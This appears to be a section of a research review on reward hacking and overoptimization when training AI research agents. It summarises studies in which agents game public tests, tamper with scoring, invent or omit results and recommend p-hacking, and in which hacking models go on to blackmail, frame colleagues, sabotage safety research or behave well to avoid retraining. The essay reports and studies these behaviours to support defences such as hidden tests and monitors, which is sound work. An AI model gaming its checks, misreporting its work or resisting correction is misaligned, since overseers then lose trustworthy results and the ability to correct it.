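In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as a language model keeps training against a flawed reward model. Human ratings were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters, and its score, called the gold score, counted as true quality. They used this model to label pairs of answers to ordinary requests, and trained much smaller reward models on those comparisons. They then trained a language model against a small reward model and tracked both the small model's score and the gold score.

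The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. A simple formula fitted the gold score well:

gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting version, so it measures how far training has moved the model. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gold score is 1.00 at *d* = 1, peaks at 1.36 at *d* = 2.7, and returns to its starting level of 0 at *d* = 7.4. The small model's score would keep rising over this whole range, so a trainer who saw only that score would miss the decline.

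Searching without training gives a similar curve. When the small reward model picks the best of *n* answers, the gold score follows d × (α − β × d). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000. The same effect probably inflated the scores of the papers that CycleResearcher's developers picked from batches of 100.

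Random error in the judge can't explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Plans that score 2 points above the mean then have an expected true quality 1 point above it. Selecting for higher scores still improves true quality, but only by half as much as it raises the scores. True quality can fall only if the errors behave differently, for instance if they grow larger among the highest-scoring plans.

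Better reward models delayed overoptimization. Larger reward models gave higher gold scores, as did training them on more comparisons, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Increasing the size of the model being optimized from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters did not make overoptimization worse. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model, but the larger model gained less from the training.

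These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, and the "true" quality was itself a score from a model, so the constants are a poor guide to a planner trained today. The shape of the curve applies more widely. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have also found it in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

### Shortcuts planted in the data

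Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, measured how often agents take a shortcut that they could ignore. They ran seven agents, none of which they trained, on small machine-learning problems. Each agent repeatedly edited a program to raise the score of its predictions on a public test set, but could not edit the scoring program. The researchers also kept a hidden test set on which the shortcut did not work.

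There were three kinds of problem:

- **Shared sources.** Rows from the same source, such as one user or device, appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could look up a source's typical answer instead of predicting it.
- **Near-duplicates.** Each public test row had a near-copy in the training data with the same answer.
- **No signal.** The answers were coin flips, so the honest result was an accuracy of about 50%.

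Two language models judged whether each run's final program owed its improvement to the shortcut. Averaged over both judges, 57.1% did. The rate was 82.5% on problems with shared sources, 72.5% on those with near-duplicates and 16.3% on those with no signal. On the no-signal problems, agents often broke the rules by reading the test answers, but the judges counted this only if the final program depended on those answers.

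In half of the runs, the instructions also warned against such shortcuts. The table shows how often each agent hacked.

| Agent | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
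| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The warning made a large difference only for GPT-5.4. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it had no effect. They hacked in 56.3% of runs with this request and 55.6% without it. Kimi's rate is low partly because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs.

The gains from hacking carried over poorly to the hidden test. In the two kinds of problem with numerical answers, the typical hacked program's prediction error was 1.005 higher on the hidden test than on the public one, compared with 0.012 higher for other programs. This difference does not independently confirm the judges' verdicts, because the judges could see the hidden scores. But a third judge, from a model family that none of the agents belonged to, gave a similar overall rate of 59.5%.

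Two findings count against the view that some of these runs could be obedience or poor statistics rather than hacking. The warning had only a small effect, and for six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the runs that both judges called hacking showed some awareness of the problem in the agent's own records. The case for the milder view is that agents in the runs without the warning had been told to raise the public score, and the shortcut did raise it.

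Hacking can also persist within a run. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played ten word-guessing games in a row, with a memory that carried over and a hidden shortcut to the solution. Two of the five models never used the shortcut. The others often needed several games to discover it, but almost always used it again after the first time. The models weren't trained between games, so an agent that remembers lessons from earlier experiments could learn a hack and repeat it in the same way.

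### Keeping the measurement out of reach

The simplest way to stop an agent from editing the program that scores it is to remove its access to that program. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) tested this with two language models on three machine-learning tasks. When working normally, the agents tried to tamper with the scoring in about half the runs. Locking the scoring program eliminated these attempts but increased the typical running time by 25–31%.

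Locking the scoring program stopped tampering but did not keep agents away from the test data. That needed a separate restriction, and in scripted tests only the two together blocked both kinds of attack. BaitBench shows a further limit of locking. Its scoring program was read-only from the start, but agents did not need to alter it to game the reward because the public test was incomplete.

Hidden tests deal with that problem better. *SpecBench* (2026) uses them on programming projects ranging from small file readers to operating-system kernels. It measures hacking as the difference between the agent's results on tests it can see and its results on hidden ones.

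Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used hidden scores to choose between versions of an agent. All versions used the same language model, Gemini 3 Flash, and differed only in their scaffold, the surrounding code that decides which solution to work on next and what goes into the prompt. Over eight days, a second agent proposed 99 rewrites of the scaffold. The software ran each working version on a set of research tasks and kept a rewrite only if its hidden score was the best so far, which happened seven times.

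Srikanth and colleagues then had some of these versions do a different kind of task, writing faster kernels for graphics processors. The agent saw how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks and checked how much of the speed-up remained. The table shows how many of 38 combinations of kernel and training program they counted as reward hacking.

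| Version of the agent | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 55% |
| After 47 rewrite proposals | 39% |
| After 85 rewrite proposals | 32% |
| Scaffold designed by people over two years | 39% |

The fall from 55% to 32% is about nine of the 38 combinations. The final version beat the human design by about three combinations, a difference that could easily be chance. Lost speed-ups also include cases other than cheating, since a kernel can be faster for legitimate reasons when run by itself.

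Nobody knows which rewrite reduced the rate. In the final scaffold, every request for code includes a reminder that a hidden test will score the program. The scaffold also has a rule against picking solutions with suspiciously high scores, but that rule never changed which solution the agent chose, so it can't be the cause. One rewrite repaired a scoring script that marked every test case as failed whenever one failed.

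This experiment selected software and did not train a planner, but a trainer can similarly compare saved versions of a planner on hidden tests and keep the best. The hidden score must not become the reward, because a planner trained on it can adapt to the test's peculiarities without ever seeing the test. Repeated selection also makes a hidden test less reliable, though more slowly, so Srikanth and colleagues confirmed their gains on four benchmarks they had not used to choose the scaffold.

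### Reading the record of a run

Some hacks leave both the public and hidden scores looking normal, because the agent has obtained the hidden test's data or chosen which results to report. Detecting these hacks requires reading what the agent did, and Li and colleagues tested whether language models can do this.

HackBench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, consists of 169 records of agents working on 13 long machine-learning tasks. The agents ran on GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, and neither model was trained on the scores. In 41 of the records, the agent itself hacked. The researchers made the other 128 by inserting a hack into an existing record and adjusting the later output to match. The hacks included inventing results, altering the scoring, leaving out unfavourable outcomes and replacing the required model with an easier one.

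A typical record was more than a million characters long and contained 264 commands, only one of which was part of the hack. Claude Opus 5 did best at finding the commands involved in the hack. On average, it found 73% of them, and 70% of the commands it flagged were correct. Its combined score was 64.9 out of 100. Muse Wonder, a model from Meta, scored 61.5, and the other six models scored below 53.

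Every record contained a hack, so the results do not show how often a monitor would accuse an honest agent or how common hacking is. Li and colleagues mention that agents in early trials rarely hacked when the instructions explicitly forbade it, so the researchers had to insert most of the examples. BaitBench's warning was much less effective. Its shortcuts lay in the data and resembled ordinary modelling, and a ban on tampering or invented results is easier to follow than a warning about shortcuts of that kind.

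Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows that a judge can catch problems that a score misses. An agent had to write research tasks that other AI models would find difficult, so low scores for those models counted as success. The easiest way to get low scores is to write impossible tasks, so a separate judge checked each version for five qualities, including correctness and feasibility. In one run, the fifth version had the lowest score so far, 47.4, but failed the feasibility check. The agent went back to an earlier version and eventually reached 43.5 with tasks that passed all five checks.

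That judge was also a language model, and an agent trained against it could learn to satisfy it without writing better tasks. Monitoring is safer when the monitor's verdict is not used in the reward.

### Deciding the analysis in advance

Selective reporting was a problem in science long before AI agents. If a treatment has no effect and a researcher runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64%. Picking that result after the fact is called p-hacking. It exploits an incomplete measure, because the significance test doesn't account for the other 19 attempts.

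With agents, the extra attempts take almost no effort. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helped staff analyse experiments comparing two versions of a product. In several sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing readings from unfavourable days. Some users had asked for this more or less openly. The organization now audits finished sessions for searches across measures or time periods, exclusions added afterwards, and experiments extended once the results were known.

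A request usually has to be fairly explicit to have a large effect. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) cites two studies in which direct instructions led agents to inflate their estimates, while hints at the desired answer shifted them only modestly. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) told two agents to choose, among defensible analyses, the one closest to a given hypothesis. One agent's share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which is within the margin of error, but its written verdict on the hypothesis reversed. A plan fixed in advance should therefore specify what would count as support for the hypothesis, as well as which analysis to run.

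None of these agents was trained on the outcome of its analyses. Rewarding a planner for significant results would apply the same pressure at every training update, even if no one asked for them.

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting data, is the usual safeguard against p-hacking. It works for an agent in a chemistry laboratory, since nobody can know a yield before running the reaction. Computer experiments are easier to try in private. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that in studies that use language models as instruments, a researcher can run the whole analysis on an existing model before registering it. The paper proposes registering an analysis that will run on a model nobody has yet. For a planner whose experiments run as code, a log of every run would give some of the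 same protection.

Independent replication, in which someone else repeats the experiment with new data, reduces the chance of rewarding a lucky result. If the 20 tests produce one false positive, a new test of that result has only a 5% chance of repeating it. In one case that Li and colleagues cite, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, watched agents compete in the nanoGPT speedrun. Some agents gained time by stopping as soon as a run reached the target, and METR needed the contest's human maintainer to distinguish these brittle gains from real ones. Repeating the runs would expose many of the brittle gains. Replication does not help when both experiments share the same fault, such as a pipette that delivers the wrong volume, and nobody seems to have measured yet how much it reduces hacking in trained planners.

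### Drift penalties and early stopping

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty, which is meant to limit overoptimization, did not measurably improve true quality. At any distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, while the small reward model's score was higher with it. The penalty only made training settle earlier, so it worked much like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that other training settings might give a different result.

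More recent evidence also suggests that a mild drift penalty does not prevent hacking. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open-weight models on programming problems whose scoring had known flaws. All four learned to hack at most of the penalty strengths tested (β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02). With the strongest penalty, one model more often reasoned about an honest solution and then submitted a hack without mentioning it. If that happens more widely, a drift penalty could make hacking harder for a monitor to detect.

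Early stopping needs a reliable way to measure when true quality has peaked. For a scientific planner, this could be a batch of real experiments or an expert's opinion, which the trainer has to pay for repeatedly. Early stopping also limits the damage without improving the judge, so the planner stops well short of what it could have learned from better feedback.

### Correcting a cheap judge with expert feedback

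Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how much is lost by stopping early and how much expert feedback can recover. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to plan research in AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). The model received a project proposal and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. They used about 300 proposals for training and 60 for testing.

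The cheap judge was another copy of Haiku. The "expert" was the stronger Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote a detailed assessment of each plan and gave it a score. Ye and Benton used it in place of human scientists so that they could afford to measure the best possible outcome. Training on the expert's scores throughout took on the order of 100,000 assessments and raised the average score by 18 points. They then measured what share of this gain each cheaper method recovered:

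| Source of the reward | Share of the gain recovered | Expert assessments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge, stopped when the expert's score began to fall | 39% | Only for occasional checks |
| Cheap judge with a rubric based on the expert's feedback | About 35% | About 30 times fewer |
| Cheap judge fine-tuned on the expert's feedback | 100% | 10 times fewer |

When the planner was trained against the uncorrected judge, the expert's score rose and then fell within a few hundred updates, which is the usual pattern of overoptimization. The turning point varied considerably between runs, and overoptimization was hard to reverse once it began, so there is good reason to check often.

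Putting the expert's guidance into a rubric was no better than using the original judge. Fine-tuning the judge worked much better. In the lighter version of this method, the judge first learned to imitate 3,000 expert assessments. After every 250 updates of the planner, the expert assessed another 1,500 of its latest plans, and the judge trained on those too. The judge therefore kept learning about the kinds of plan the planner had recently begun to write, as LM2LM's outcome predictor did after each batch of real experiments.

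The expert's written comments mattered more than the scores. Ye and Benton tested this on a second task, in which a smaller model wrote short stories. When the judge was trained only to predict the expert's scores, the model overoptimized against it within 200 updates every time, even after fresh corrections. A judge trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both. Comments help narrow down the many possible reasons for a high score.

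They also derived a rough test of whether a judge is good enough to train on. For a small update, the expert's score should rise if the judge's advantages and the expert's are positively correlated within each group of plans. The correlation fell as training went on, and the expert's score sometimes dropped while the correlation was still positive. A clean estimate of the correlation takes about a thousand expert assessments, too many to run the test often.

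The method reduces the work for human experts but still requires a lot of it. A tenth of 100,000 assessments is 10,000, which would take 7,500 hours at the 45 minutes per comparison that Goel and colleagues allowed their experts. Human experts also disagree with each other more than repeated calls to one model do. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and nobody carried out the planned experiments. A corrected judge imitates the expert's opinion more closely, including any tendency to overrate ideas that would fail in practice.

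### Whether learned hacking spreads to other behaviour

A planner that learns to game its reward produces worse research, and some researchers suspect that it may also start to misbehave in unrelated ways. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models trained on programming tasks with exploitable scoring went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals (recounted in Jose and Stastny, 2026, *Shallow Beliefs*). Some of the models also behaved well only to avoid being retrained.

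Jose and Stastny reproduced the basic effect with Llama 3.3, Meta's 70-billion-parameter open-weight model. They used GRPO to train it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests that correct solutions would fail, and the instructions mentioned the weaknesses in the scoring. By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack did so almost every time. Jose and Stastny then tested the models in invented situations, including one where a model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague to gain more influence. Misconduct rose as models learned to hack, but not in runs where the model never learned to.

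A technique called inoculation prompting prevented most of this misconduct. During training, the models were told that passing the tests was the only goal and that hacking was acceptable in this case. They still hacked, but they scored about the same on misconduct as models that had never learned to hack. This is probably because a model with permission to hack doesn't learn to associate its own behaviour with breaking rules. The technique is of limited use for a scientific planner, which would still hack and produce plans that are just as worthless.

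Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same attitude beforehand, with about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful and harmless. The models expressed this view when questioned, even under pressure. But after learning to hack, they behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, with runs scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined scale of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The models' stated attitudes were therefore a poor guide to how later training would change them.

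The spread from hacking to misconduct is less consistent in other models. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained models that hacked reliably but did not reliably show misconduct. When the instructions described the hacks, the worst runs showed misconduct in 4.0–6.4% of tests. When the models had learned about the hacks from documents, the highest rate was 12.8%, mostly because one model framed a colleague in 65% of attempts. The largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, showed almost no increase in misconduct in the first setting and did not learn to hack in the second. According to Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues also saw no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

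*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured a model's tendency to hack during training, using only programming tasks. This measure explained 77% of the variation in the model's misaligned answers to unrelated questions. A strong correlation is not surprising, because both quantities rise as training goes on. But the hacking measure began to rise about 45 updates before the misaligned answers did, so it might serve as an early warning. This timing does not prove that one causes the other.

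A broader review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rates the two studies of reward hacking it examines as weak evidence in favour of concern. In one of them, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without having been trained to do so. This happened in less than 1% of attempts, and further training against gaming reduced it but did not eliminate it. The review mainly objects that such a series of tasks may never arise in ordinary training.

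The same objection applies to problems with deliberately wrong tests and instructions that describe the hacks. All of these experiments also trained general language models, mostly on programming, rather than planners of scientific experiments. A more limited kind of spread may matter sooner for science. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models that had learned to hack in one setting also hacked in domains they had not trained on, so a planner trained on poorly protected computer experiments could also hack unprotected measurements in a laboratory.
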